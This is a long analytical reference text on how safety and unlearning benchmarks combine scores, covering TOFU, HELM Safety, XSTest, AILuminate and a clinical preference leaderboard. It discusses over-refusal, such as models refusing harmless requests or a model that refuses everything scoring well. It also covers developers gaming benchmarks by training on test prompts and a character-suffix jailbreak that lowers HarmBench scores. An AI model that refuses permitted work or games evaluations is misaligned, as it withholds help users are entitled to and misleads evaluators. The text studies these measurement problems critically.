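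### Score the reference models first

Both frameworks print the reference models' scores beside the ranking, but neither uses them to test the formula. Researchers could test it in a few minutes by scoring the retain model and the original model before ranking any method. The retain model should score highest, or at least no method should clearly beat it. The original model should score below every method that forgets something without serious damage. The gap between the two reference models should also be large compared with the differences between methods.

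The next table applies this check to the formulas in this section. Both reused scores are for a 1-billion-parameter model and TOFU's 10% forget set.

| Score | Retain model | Best method | Original model | Methods below the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dorna and colleagues, harmonic | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.00 | 0 of 8 |
| The same, arithmetic | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0 of 8 |
| The same, minimum | 0.31 | 0.47 | 0.00 | 0 of 8 |
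| The same, harmonic without privacy | 0.47 | 0.87 | 0.00 | 0 of 8 |
| *Spectral Unlearning*, harmonic | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.18 | none |
| Li and colleagues, harmonic without privacy | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.16 | 0 of 7 |
| *Open-MMUnlearning*, arithmetic | 0.638 | 0.647 | 0.622 | 3 of 10 |
| The same, harmonic | 0.603 | 0.612 | 0.583 | 4 of 10 |

Dorna and colleagues' score without privacy fails the check, as do both versions of the Open-MMUnlearning score. The minimum also fails, since it would rank RMU first with 0.47, ahead of the retain model, whose forgetting score lowers its rank.

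Passing doesn't prove that a formula is sound. The harmonic and arithmetic means of OpenUnlearning's three components both pass, yet GradDiff ranks last under one and second under the other. Li and colleagues' score passes only because no method in their table overshoots far enough to benefit from this flaw: a model that suppressed the forgotten material completely would match the retain model's score of 0.64 with a utility of 0.47, compared with the retain model's 0.71 (calculated for this reference).

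It therefore helps to add a deliberately ruined model, such as one that gradient ascent has reduced to repeating a word. Such a model can also be added when the aim is to remove dangerous knowledge and no retain model exists. *Spectral Unlearning* measures this kind of unlearning by the average improvement over the original model on three multiple-choice tests. Accuracy should fall on questions about biological and cyber weapons and stay high on MMLU, the general knowledge test. The original model scores 0 by definition, and the paper's best method scores 0.155. But a model that guessed every answer would score 0.076, more than the 0.057 that NPO gets with the usual optimiser (calculated for this reference). NPO kept an MMLU accuracy of 0.542, compared with 0.25 for guessing.

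The original model's privacy score can also serve as a threshold, so that the minimum comes from the data instead of a designer's judgement. In Dorna and colleagues' results that score is 0.10, and four of the eight methods (AltPO, NPO, IdkDPO and GradDiff) score lower. By this measure, they left the model further from the privacy ideal than it was before unlearning. Excluding them removes nearly all the disagreement between the formulas. The other four finish in the order SimNPO, RMU, UNDIAL, IdkNLL under both the harmonic and the arithmetic mean, and leaving privacy out of the score only swaps SimNPO and RMU.

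## HELM Safety and a test of twenty models: averaging different kinds of harm

A model that refuses every request can serve as a reference for checking the formula behind a chatbot safety ranking, where no retain model is available. A model that refuses everything would score about 0.69 out of 1 on HELM Safety, a leaderboard from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models. If it refused everything except multiple-choice questions, it would score about 0.88 and rank above two well-known models from 2025 (calculated for this report).

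### How HELM Safety computes its score

*HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) combines five existing tests because each developer was reporting results on its own narrow selection. The leaderboard started with 24 models, and the current version, 1.17.0, covers 81.

| Test | Prompts | Content |
|---|---|---|
| BBQ | 58,492 | Multiple-choice questions that tempt a model to rely on stereotypes |
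| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 | Short, plainly harmful requests |
| HarmBench | 400 | Harmful requests, including ones about cybercrime, weapons and copyrighted text |
| Anthropic Red Team | 995 | Prompts that people wrote to make a model misbehave |
| XSTest | 450 | 250 harmless requests that sound harmful, and 200 harmful ones |

The BBQ figure comes from the launch post. The other figures are for the current version and come from Stanford AIMS Lab's *SimpleSafetyTests*, *HarmBench*, *Anthropic Red Team* and *XSTest* pages.

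The BBQ score is the share of correct answers. On the other four tests, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B grade each response, and HELM averages their grades. Kaiyom and colleagues chose these judges partly because other models refused to grade harmful text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then ranked safest on the leaderboard, graded only 73% of one weak model's HarmBench responses.

HELM Safety takes the plain mean of five test scores, while some other HELM leaderboards have used a mean win rate. Three of the tests measure only harmful compliance, and one measures bias. The fifth, XSTest, measures both harmful compliance and over-refusal, since it includes subtly harmful requests and harmless ones, such as how to kill a computer process. The 250 harmless requests are 56% of XSTest, so over-refusal gets 11% of the total weight. Harmful compliance gets 69% and bias gets 20%.

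With these shares, a model that refuses one more percentage point of harmful requests on every test raises its score as long as it refuses fewer than 6.2 more percentage points of harmless requests (calculated for this reference). This trade-off rate follows from the number of tests and the mix of prompts in XSTest, and HELM's designers may never have intended it.

### Six models under other formulas

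The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) lists the component scores of six models from version 1.16.0. The last three columns of the table were calculated for this reference from these rounded scores. "XSTest at half" gives XSTest 50% of the weight and each of the other tests 12.5%.

| Model | HarmBench | Simple Safety Tests | BBQ | Red Team | XSTest | Arithmetic | XSTest at half | Harmonic |
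|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.982 | 0.978 | 0.982 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.970 | 0.966 | 0.969 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.65 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.914 | 0.943 | 0.889 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.66 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.906 | 0.930 | 0.885 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.47 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.866 | 0.898 | 0.797 |
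| Grok-4 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.838 | 0.888 | 0.744 |

The ranking stays the same under either alternative. As XSTest's weight increases, the first change is Grok-4 overtaking R1, which happens only when the weight exceeds two thirds. GPT-5 also dominates Llama, R1 and Grok-4 on these rounded figures, so none of those three could come first under any formula that ranks a model above those it dominates.

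XSTest also contains harmful requests, so giving it half the weight gives over-refusal less than half. Over-refusal gets half only if XSTest has 90% of the weight. At that weight, Gemini overtakes GPT-5, Llama overtakes Claude, and Grok-4 overtakes R1. But the XSTest scores within these pairs differ by one or two percentage points, and a score of 0.97 on 450 prompts has a standard error of about 0.8 points.

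The order is stable mostly because it depends largely on one test. HarmBench scores range from 0.40 to 0.98, while scores on each of the other tests vary by no more than 0.08. HarmBench accounts for four fifths of GPT-5's lead over Grok-4, although its stated weight is one fifth. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) found the same imbalance across all 81 models in the current version of HELM Safety. When only perfect grades from both judges counted as a pass, the average pass rate was between 0.92 and 0.94 on SimpleSafetyTests, the Red Team prompts and the harmful part of XSTest, but 0.67 on HarmBench.

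The version of HarmBench therefore matters more than the formula. The leaderboard's version contains only direct harmful questions, whereas the original benchmark also disguises them with attack methods. Kaiyom and colleagues tested nine models with and without one of these attacks, which adds a string of odd characters to each request. The attack lowered scores by 26% on average. Llama 3 8B rose from sixth to third, and GPT-4 Turbo fell from third to sixth. Kendall's tau between the two rankings is only 0.61 (calculated for this reference).

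### A model that refuses everything

A model that refuses everything scores 1 on the three tests of harmful requests. On XSTest it scores 200/450, or 0.44, assuming that refusing a harmless request scores 0. If it also refuses BBQ's multiple-choice questions, it scores 0 there and 0.69 overall. It wouldn't necessarily rank last, since the lowest score in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) is 0.63.

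The model that refuses averages 0.88, ahead of R1 and Grok-4, if it answers BBQ as well as R1 does. A harmonic mean puts it almost level with R1, at 0.796 against 0.797. Raising XSTest's weight works better. With any weight between 27% and two thirds, the model that refuses comes last and the six real models keep their order (calculated for this reference).

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the developer's paper introducing R1, gives over-refusal even less weight in its average. It adds a sixth test, Do-Not-Answer, which also consists of requests that a model should refuse, so over-refusal's share of a plain average falls from 11% to 9%.

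### Combining the two failures in one score

The weight on over-refusal matters more for models that differ widely on it. Al Hasan and Biswas also ran their models on XSTest. Falcon3-7B refused 16.0% of the harmless requests and complied with none of the harmful ones, while DeepSeek-R1-32B refused none of the harmless requests and complied unsafely with 14.5% of the harmful ones. (The paper prints 8.89% and 6.44%, but these are apparently shares of all 450 prompts, so the rates here are recalculated.)

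If over-refusal has one ninth of the weight, as in HELM's average, and harmful compliance has the rest, Falcon leads DeepSeek by 0.98 to 0.87. With equal weights, that large lead disappears and DeepSeek is ahead by 0.93 to 0.92, which is within the margin of error.

QCRI's *XS Test*, from a safety evaluation platform, merges the two failures directly:

score = (harmless requests accepted + harmful requests refused) / all requests

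The formula gives Qwen-2.5-72B 100%, DeepSeek-R1-32B 93.6% and Falcon3-7B 91.1% on Al Hasan and Biswas's 2026 results, if any safe reply to a harmful request counts as a refusal (calculated for this reference). On the same 450 prompts, a model that refuses everything scores 44% and one that answers everything scores 56%, so both rank far below any usable model. But the mix of prompts determines how much each kind of failure counts. With 200 harmless and 250 harmful requests, the two extreme models would swap scores.

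*SSP-Bench* (2026) reports safety and over-refusal separately. Models that refused more harmful prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.84. Models in the Qwen 3.5 family scored 98–99% on safety but answered only 78–84% of harmless prompts. A model that scored 98% on safety and answered 78% of harmless prompts would get a combined score of 88% with equal weights, but 96% if over-refusal counted for one-ninth of the score, as in HELM (calculated for this reference).

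XSTest may be a poor measure of that share. Models' XSTest scores had a weak negative correlation with their scores on *SSP-Bench*'s newly generated over-refusal prompts (Kendall's tau of −0.16), which suggests that the two tests measure different kinds of needless refusal.

### Twenty models and ten kinds of harm

HELM Safety averages different kinds of failure, but an average can hide a lot even when all its components measure harmful responses. Contreras (2026), in *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models*, wrote ten safety policies and used software from the company Aymara to generate 25 prompts for each. The software also judged the responses, and its judgments matched a human rater's on 93% of a sample. Removing the prompts that the software had judged inconsistently left 226.

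The mean score across all models and domains was 73.2%, the median was 82.2%, and the standard deviation was 26.0 percentage points. The mean is lower than the median because a few domains had very low scores.

| Domain | Mean safe rate | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 95.7% | 77.3% | 100.0% |
| Malicious use | 91.8% | 68.0% | 100.0% |
| Hate speech and bias | 91.1% | 68.2% | 100.0% |
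| Illegal activities | 84.6% | 52.0% | 100.0% |
| Self-harm | 79.5% | 50.0% | 100.0% |
| Copyright | 76.6% | 27.3% | 100.0% |
| Child and animal abuse | 75.0% | 43.5% | 95.7% |
| Sexually explicit content | 60.0% | 8.7% | 100.0% |
| Unqualified professional advice | 53.8% | 20.0% | 90.0% |
| Privacy and impersonation | 24.3% | 9.1% | 45.5% |

Claude Haiku 3.5 came first overall with an average of 86.2% and had the best result on privacy and impersonation, where it responded safely to only 45.5% of prompts. A threshold of 50% in every domain would therefore have excluded all twenty models, including the six best, which all averaged above 83%. The low privacy scores may partly reflect a strict policy, as Contreras acknowledges that developers may regard impersonating a public figure as satire.

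Haiku ranks first because of its score on privacy, even though that was its worst domain. The other five leading models did worse, each with a lowest score of 31.8%, almost certainly also on privacy. Without the privacy domain, Haiku would fall from first to fifth and Claude Sonnet 4 would rank first. Ranking models by their worst domain would keep Haiku first but lift Grok 3 from 13th to joint second (calculated for this reference).

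Contreras found that no two models differed significantly after correcting for the number of comparisons. But that analysis treats differences between domains as random noise, even though every model faced the same ten domains. Domains account for about 64% of the variation in scores and models for about 15%. Removing the domain differences lowers the gap needed for significance between two models from about 41 points to roughly 21 (estimated for this reference from the published statistics). The difference between Haiku and the lowest-ranked model, Command R, easily exceeds that. The top six models are within three points of each other and still don't differ significantly.

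The study doesn't test for over-refusal and counts refusals as safe, so a model that refused everything would score 100% and rank above all twenty models.

### Severity and the number of tests as hidden weights

When every domain has equal weight, dividing a topic into more domains makes it count for more, even if the models behave the same. If Contreras had split privacy and impersonation into two domains with the same results, the overall mean would have fallen from 73.2% to 68.8%. Splitting misinformation instead would have raised the mean to 75.3%.

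Within a test, kinds of harm with more prompts also count more. HarmBench contains 100 requests for copyrighted text and 56 about chemical or biological harm, so failing all the copyright requests lowers a model's HELM Safety score by 0.050, while failing all the chemical and biological ones lowers it by 0.028. Because the tests have different lengths, one prompt from SimpleSafetyTests counts four times as much as one from HarmBench and about ten times as much as one from the Red Team set (calculated for this reference).

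Stewart and colleagues argue that copyright requests measure something different, because whether a model reproduces a protected text depends mostly on what it memorised in training. They fitted statistical models to predict which requests each chatbot passes. A version with separate scores for direct requests, requests with added context and copyright requests predicted held-out results better than the best single-score version. The scores for direct and contextual requests correlated at 0.79, but copyright scores correlated with them at only 0.45 and 0.60. Separating direct from contextual requests still improved the predictions after they removed the copyright requests, but by much less.

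They accept that a score built from several behaviours can still rank overall safety. The difficulty is deciding what "overall" should mean when harms differ in severity and frequency. One reasonable definition is expected harm:

expected harm = f₁s₁p₁ + f₂s₂p₂ + … + fₙsₙpₙ

For each kind of request, let f be how often users make it, p the share of those requests that the model answers unsafely, and s the harm done by one unsafe answer. The model's expected harm is the sum of f × p × s over all kinds of request. A safety average uses only p, so with equal weights it is guaranteed to rank models in the same order as expected harm only if f × s is the same for every kind of request.

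Suppose model H answers 30% of requests for copyrighted text and 1% of requests for help with weapons, while model J answers 10% and 3%. J has the better average safe rate, 93.5% to H's 84.5%. Now suppose copyright requests are 1,000 times as common as weapons requests, and one unsafe answer about weapons does 100,000 times as much harm as one copied text. J then causes more than twice as much expected harm as H. The two models cause equal expected harm if a weapons answer is 10,000 times as harmful, and J is safer if it is only 1,000 times as harmful.

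The best excuse for equal weights is that nobody knows these multipliers precisely. But weighting harms equally is also a judgement about their severity, and almost nobody would defend it in this example. Designers could at least group harms by severity before averaging, and some leaderboards let one grave failure override the rest of the score.

### When averaging helps

One argument for averaging is that single tests are noisy. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, gave one judge model 12 versions of its instructions, all with the same definition of harm. The share of DeepSeek V3's HarmBench responses that it judged harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. A swing of that size on one of five tests would move their mean by only about 5 percentage points.

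If the errors in n tests are independent and equally large, averaging divides the typical error by √n. This helps most when the models differ on every test. Suppose two models differ by 0.05 on each of five tests, and the typical error in each difference is 0.02. The gap is 2.5 times the error on a single test and 5.6 times the error on the average. But if the models differ only on HarmBench, averaging shrinks the gap to 0.01 and the error to 0.009, so the gap is barely larger than the error. HELM Safety is closer to the second case because its saturated tests add some noise and very little information about which leading model is safer.

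HELM's use of two judges should reduce some of the noise within HarmBench. In Zhang's experiment, rewording the judge's instructions changed the rankings less than the scores. The average Kendall's tau between rankings was 0.89, DeepSeek V3 was always last, and most reversals involved models in the middle. Copyright, the category with the most weight in HarmBench, was also the most sensitive to the wording, with a swing of 39.6 percentage points, compared with 4.3 for chemical and biological harm.

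AIR-Bench, another Stanford leaderboard, covers risks named in company policies and government regulations. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM AIR Benchmark* (2025), the same six models finish in the same order as on HELM Safety, but their scores range from 0.40 to 0.93 instead of 0.84 to 0.98. Agreement between two sets of prompts makes it less likely that the order is an accident of one test.

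A broad mean is also harder to game. A developer who trains a model on SimpleSafetyTests' 100 prompts can affect only a fifth of the HELM Safety score, and most leading models already score close to 1 on that test. Contreras keeps most of the study's prompts private to prevent similar gaming. A broad mean protects much less against indiscriminate refusal than against training on one test's prompts, because refusing everything raises the score on three of HELM Safety's five tests and on every domain in Contreras's study.

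## AILuminate and a clinical leaderboard: grades and safety overrides

AILuminate, a benchmark from the nonprofit consortium MLCommons, grades chatbots' safety from Poor to Excellent. The overall grade is based on an average across twelve kinds of harm, so a chatbot that responds unsafely to three quarters of prompts about chemical, nuclear and similar weapons could still get Very Good. A 2026 ranking of chatbots for medical use dealt with safety failures one vote at a time. If a clinician preferred an answer that they had also rated as more harmful or less accurate, the vote counted for the other answer.

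### How AILuminate assigns grades

*AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes 12,000 hidden English prompts, 1,000 for each of twelve hazards. Five hazards are physical: violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and indiscriminate weapons. Five are nonphysical: intellectual property, defamation, nonviolent crimes, hate and privacy. The other two, sexual content and specialised advice, are harmful only in some settings. The prompts imitate malicious or vulnerable users, some of whom know simple tricks, such as claiming to be a safety researcher.

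Several AI models judge together whether each response violates written rules. MLCommons keeps these judges secret so that developers can't build them into a chatbot as a filter. It then compares the result with a reference system:

relative rate = system's share of violating responses / reference system's share

MLCommons sets the reference using the two safest open-weight systems with fewer than 15 billion parameters. It takes the worse of their two results, both overall and for each hazard. It still uses the same five grades. The last two columns of the table come from its report on the chatbot Claude 3.5 Haiku in *English (US) official benchmark for general purpose AI chat model (V1.0)*.

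| Grade | Relative rate | Violating responses, weapons | Violating responses, hate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | any, if at most 0.1% of responses violate the rules | up to 0.1% | up to 0.1% |
| Very Good | up to 0.5 | up to 12.2% | up to 5.6% |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 | 12.2–36.6% | 5.6–16.7% |
| Fair | 1.5 to 3 | 36.6–73.2% | 16.7–33.3% |
| Poor | 3 or more | 73.2% or more | 33.3% or more |

Dividing the cut-off for Poor by three gives the reference rate, which is 24.4% for weapons and 11.1% for hate. A chatbot can therefore get a grade of Good on weapons when the judges find violations in a quarter of its responses. The true rate is probably lower. MLCommons designed the judges to miss as few violations as possible, so they raise many false alarms.

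### One poor category out of twelve

The overall grade uses the share of violating responses among all 12,000. Since every hazard has the same number of prompts, this share equals the simple average of the twelve hazard rates, so a low rate on one hazard can offset a high rate on another, as in HELM Safety's average.

The twelve reference rates average 18.7%. The overall reference rate can't be higher than that, because each hazard's reference uses the worse of the two systems. The table assumes an overall rate of exactly 18.7%, so Very Good extends to 9.35% and Good to 28%. The two systems are invented, and the results were calculated for this report.

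| System | Eleven hazards | Weapons | Pooled rate | Grade from pooled rate | Worst hazard grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 9% each | 9% | 9.0% | Very Good | Good |
| Q | 2% each | 75% | 8.1% | Very Good | Poor |

Q has the better pooled rate, although it fails three out of four weapons prompts. If the overall reference rate is lower than 18.7%, either system could drop to Good, but no further. With a reference rate of 18.7%, a system that failed every weapons prompt and no others would also get Very Good, with a pooled rate of 8.3%. A system could be Poor on six hazards and still get Good overall if it did well enough on the other six.

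MLCommons also publishes the hazard grades, so anyone who opened Q's report would see the Poor grade. But Ghosh and colleagues intend the overall grade for nontechnical people making yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a system. MLCommons also lets vendors advertise the overall grade alone, provided they name the system, the language and version of the benchmark, and the date they looked up the result. Nontechnical readers are therefore the most likely to rely on the overall grade and miss the Poor one.

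The earlier version described in *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024) instead used the lowest of seven hazard grades as the overall grade, to avoid overstating a system's safety. Under that rule, Q would get Poor. Five of the 13 systems tested got the worst overall grade, but only three of them got it on every hazard, so the rule also hid the other two systems' better grades on some hazards.

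The lowest grade is more sensitive to mistakes, especially with more hazards. If each hazard has an independent 5% chance of getting too low a grade, at least one of seven will get one 30% of the time, and at least one of twelve 46% of the time. Sexual content is also a problem because a developer may want a chatbot for adult fiction to produce it. A reasonable compromise would be to let the worst grade on a physical hazard limit the overall grade, and to pool the other hazards.

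### Grades or numbers

In AIwire's *Shining a Light on AI Risks* (2024), Peter Mattson of MLCommons described the grades as "something that a nonexpert can actually understand and reason with". The grades also avoid implying that the judges can measure a rate as precisely as 9.2%. Ghosh and colleagues consider the judges' errors the largest source of uncertainty they have observed and acknowledge that a system's error range can span more than one grade.

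They argue that comparison with the reference removes much of this error, because the judges make the same kinds of mistakes on both systems. This is only partly true, because false alarms make systems look more alike. Suppose the judges miss no violations but wrongly flag 6% of acceptable responses. A system with a true violation rate of 2% would have a measured rate of 7.9%, and a reference with a true rate of 10% would have a measured rate of 15.4%. The relative rate would rise from 0.20 to 0.51, and the system would get Good instead of Very Good (calculated for this report).

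Systems with the same grade can also differ widely. With an overall reference rate of 18.7%, one system graded Good can produce three times as many violations as another. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* lists 15 systems, mostly from 2024, with four graded Very Good, eight Good, two Fair and one Poor. These grades leave 35 of the 105 possible pairs tied, including GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B.

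Grades also exaggerate small differences at the edge of a band. A system with a pooled rate of 9.3% gets Very Good and one with 9.4% gets Good, although they differ by about 12 responses out of 12,000. The standard error from the choice of prompts alone is about 0.27 percentage points, so chance could easily reverse the two grades. SemEval's disqualification threshold had the same problem, but AILuminate has four such edges. Showing the rate and its error range beside each grade would let buyers see when a difference in grade is trivial.

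### When the reference changes

The version 0.5 paper describes three ways to set the cut-offs. Fixed percentages are easy to understand, but nobody had good evidence for where to put them. Grading by rank penalises a safe system whenever most of its rivals are safer. A reference system ties the grades to what developers have already achieved and allows a different standard for each hazard, but it doesn't necessarily set stricter standards for worse harms. In version 1.0, weapons have the most lenient cut-offs of the twelve hazards, and child sexual exploitation has the third most lenient, because the reference systems did badly on those hazards.

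In version 0.5, the reference rate for weapons was 0.3%, the lowest of the seven hazards. The prompts, judges and reference systems all changed between versions, so a middling grade on weapons means something different in each. MLCommons requires developers to label results from outdated versions as obsolete, which discourages direct comparison.

A single new model could also change several grades on the public list. Gemma 2 9B is the only small open system graded Very Good, which means its violation rate is at most half the reference rate. If another small open system matched it, the reference rate would fall by at least half, and every system's rate relative to the reference would at least double. Gemma would drop to Good and both systems graded Fair would drop to Poor, without any change in their behaviour (calculated for this report). Ghosh and colleagues expect the reference to improve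 over time and see this as a way to raise standards. That is a sensible aim, but a buyer who needs to know whether a chatbot has become safer should compare its violation rates on the same version of the benchmark.

### Over-refusal

AILuminate doesn't measure over-refusal, so a chatbot that refused everything would probably get Excellent, a grade none of the 15 listed systems achieved. MLCommons accepts in *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* that a system could be safe and useless, but considers such a system an outlier.

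That may be true of total refusal, but some of the safest models in *SSP-Bench* refused many harmless prompts. AILuminate would give such models full credit for each harmful request they refuse and would not penalize them for refusing harmless ones.

Version 0.5 included harmless prompts from a "typical" user, and its designers wanted to use them to test over-refusal but lacked the resources. Version 1.0 has prompts only from malicious and vulnerable users. Ghosh and colleagues discourage developers from training a chatbot to refuse whole topics and may exclude those who do, but the benchmark cannot detect this without harmless prompts. For specialised advice, an answer with wrong medical information passes if it includes a disclaimer.

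### A clinical ranking that reverses votes

AILuminate scores only harm, whereas people who compare two chatbots usually judge many qualities at once. Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026), in *Preferred, Not Safer*, tested whether clinicians' preferences are a good guide to medical safety. More than 736 clinicians from over 28 countries cast 26,804 votes on pairs of answers from 13 models, without knowing which model wrote which answer. They also rated answers from −2 to +2 on several criteria, including harmlessness and accuracy, with −1 or −2 counting as a failure.

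The researchers turned the votes into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model a strength θ such that

probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^(θB − θA))

The table shows the twelve models for which the paper gives full results, in order of preference.

| Model | Strength | Harmlessness failures | Accuracy failures | Tested on images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.82 | 18.0% | 18.4% | no |
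| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.73 | 7.2% | 5.1% | no |
| DeepSeek Chat | 0.41 | 5.0% | 3.3% | no |
| GPT-5 | 0.33 | 14.5% | 12.3% | no |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.23 | 14.9% | 26.3% | yes |
| Pixtral Large | 0.15 | 15.7% | 30.9% | yes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.02 | 15.6% | 37.5% | yes |
| MedGemma 27B | 0.01 | 9.2% | 6.3% | no |
| Qwen-VL Max | −0.08 | 17.7% | 42.0% | yes |
| Llama 3.3 70B Meditron | −0.25 | 14.8% | 0.0% | no |
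| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.53 | 6.8% | 0.0% | no |
| GPT-4o | −0.70 | 15.7% | 35.4% | yes |

The most preferred model has the highest rate of harmlessness failures. Across the twelve models, the rank correlation between preference and a low harmlessness failure rate is only 0.06 (calculated for this reference). The paper's chart gives a correlation of −0.64, which these figures can't produce even with a thirteenth model added.

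Yet individual clinicians rarely voted against their own ratings. In 5,168 comparisons with full ratings, they preferred the less harmless answer 4.0% of the time and the less accurate one 2.1% of the time. More often, they gave the two answers equal safety ratings and chose between them on other grounds. Length, clarity and completeness, which Elhassan and colleagues call "surface" features, together predicted votes slightly better than harmlessness and accuracy did. But completeness can also matter for safety, for example when an answer leaves out a warning sign.

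Differences in the test cases probably explain much of the weak correlation. Both answers in a comparison address the same case, so a model can win votes on difficult cases even if it often fails them. Clinicians judged 86.9% of answers about electrocardiograms (ECGs) inaccurate, and only some models had to read ECGs. Elhassan and colleagues warn that the models weren't tested on identical tasks and that the study's figures don't show which model is intrinsically safer. Among the seven models not tested on images, the correlation is −0.21, so preference still doesn't identify the safer ones. However, seven models are too few for a firm conclusion.

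### What the adjustment changes

In the adjusted ranking, if a clinician prefers answer A but rates B higher on harmlessness or accuracy, the vote goes to B. The researchers then fit the Bradley–Terry model again. They report that several more cautious models moved up and some persuasive but clinically weaker ones moved down. They call the new order context-dependent, again because of the different tasks.

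The contradiction rates limit how far most models could move, because the rule would reverse only 4.0% to 6.1% of the votes with full ratings. GPT-OSS leads Gemini 2.5 Flash by 0.09, so it should win about 52% of their comparisons. If 6% of the votes between them switched to Gemini, GPT-OSS would win 46% and lose its lead. It should win 60% of its comparisons with DeepSeek Chat, and would still win 54% after the same change. Four models in the middle of the ranking, from Pixtral Large to Qwen-VL Max, are close enough that one could move by as many as three places (all calculated for this reference). Models could move further only if the reversed votes were concentrated on particular models.

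When the two safety criteria disagree, the rule always reverses the clinician's vote. Suppose answer A is more harmless and answer B is more accurate. If the clinician prefers A, the vote goes to B, and if the clinician prefers B, the vote goes to A. The rule would avoid this flaw if it reversed the vote only when the other answer dominates the preferred one on these two criteria.

The size of the difference doesn't matter either. An answer rated +1 for harmlessness loses to one rated +2, just as an answer rated −2 would. If two dangerous answers have equal ratings, the clinician's preference stands, and the winner gets as much credit as it would for beating a safe answer.

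### Failures that each method still allows

The clinical rule stops a fluent answer from winning against one the same clinician rated safer. AILuminate needs no such rule because it gives no credit for fluency or helpfulness. But both methods combine results across subjects, so a model can make up for failures in one area with good results in others. Clinicians judged 89.9% of ECG answers harmful or inaccurate, compared with 0.5% in endocrinology. Even after the votes are adjusted, a model could lose most of its ECG comparisons and still rank first by winning in other specialties.

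Both methods also depend on how other systems perform. If all the models misread an ECG, one of them still wins each vote. If the reference systems answer more weapons requests, the weapons grades become easier to achieve. A fixed limit on dangerous answers in each specialty or hazard would detect both problems. AILuminate's version 0.5 rule was closer to this than the current one, although most of its cut-offs were also relative.

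The clinical rule could also reward over-refusal. If a clinician preferred a useful answer but rated a refusal as slightly more harmless, the refusal would get the vote. Refusals were rare in this study, so this probably had little effect on the ranking. It would matter more if developers trained models to score well on the adjusted ranking.

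## Replacing averages with votes between tests

The clinical leaderboard counted clinicians' votes, but benchmark designers can also treat each test's ranking of the systems as a vote and combine the rankings into one. They then don't have to decide how many points on one test are worth a point on another. However, adding a third system can change the order of the other two, and a disastrous result on one test counts no more than any other last place.

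### Counting wins

The Borda count, named after an 18th-century French mathematician, gives a system one point for every rival it beats on every test. Mean win rate is the share of those comparisons that the system wins. With n tests and m systems,

mean win rate = Borda count / (n × (m − 1))

The formula divides every count by the same number, so both measures produce the same ranking. The table shows four invented chatbots.

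| Chatbot | Refuses harmful requests | Answers harmless requests | Answers truthfully | Avoids stereotypes | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.843 |
| L | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.825 |
| M | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.638 |
| N | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.585 |

Suppose at first that only K, L and M are in the ranking. K gets 2 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 6 points, L gets 0 + 1 + 2 + 2 = 5, and M gets 1. Each is in eight comparisons, so K's win rate is 0.75 and L's is 0.63.

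When N is added, L beats it on all four tests and rises to 9 points. K beats it on only two and rises to 8, so L takes the lead. Adding N reverses the order of K and L even though N has the lowest mean and the results for K and L haven't changed. L's developer would have a reason to enter N to change the ranking.

This also happens with real models. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) ranked 15 models on a set of history questions by their average place on accuracy, speed and length of output, which is equivalent to a Borda count. When they added Llama-2, which was less accurate than all 15, Claude 3 Opus fell from third to fifth, behind two models it had led. They found similar reversals in 44 of 57 subjects.

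### HELM's change to mean scores

*Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) describes how HELM, the Stanford project behind HELM Safety, ranked models by mean win rate. This method suits a benchmark whose tests use different measures because it needs no normalisation.

Later HELM leaderboards, including HELM Capabilities and Stanford CRFM's *HELM Arabic* (2025), use mean scores instead of win rates. This is probably because public leaderboards keep adding models, which can change a model's win rate but not its mean score. A mean score also measures how well a model performs, while a win rate only compares it with the other models listed.

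The choice can matter for individual models. Stanford CRFM's HELM Long Context (2025) lists 11 models' scores on five tests of how well they handle very long texts. The win rates below were calculated for this reference, with ties counting as half a win.

| Model | Mean score | Place | Mean win rate | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.588 | 1 | 0.92 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.530 | 2 | 0.65 | 5 |
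| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.527 | 3 | 0.70 | 3 |
| Palmyra X5 | 0.525 | 4 | 0.67 | 4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.519 | 5 | 0.72 | 2 |

GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 4 Maverick swap places, and the other models keep their order except that three tie for sixth. Maverick beats GPT-4.1 mini on three of the five tests, but two of those wins are by less than 0.01 and could easily be noise, since each test has at most 100 examples. Maverick also leads Gemini 2.0 Flash only because a smaller model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, ranks between them on one test. Without Flash Lite, the two would tie.

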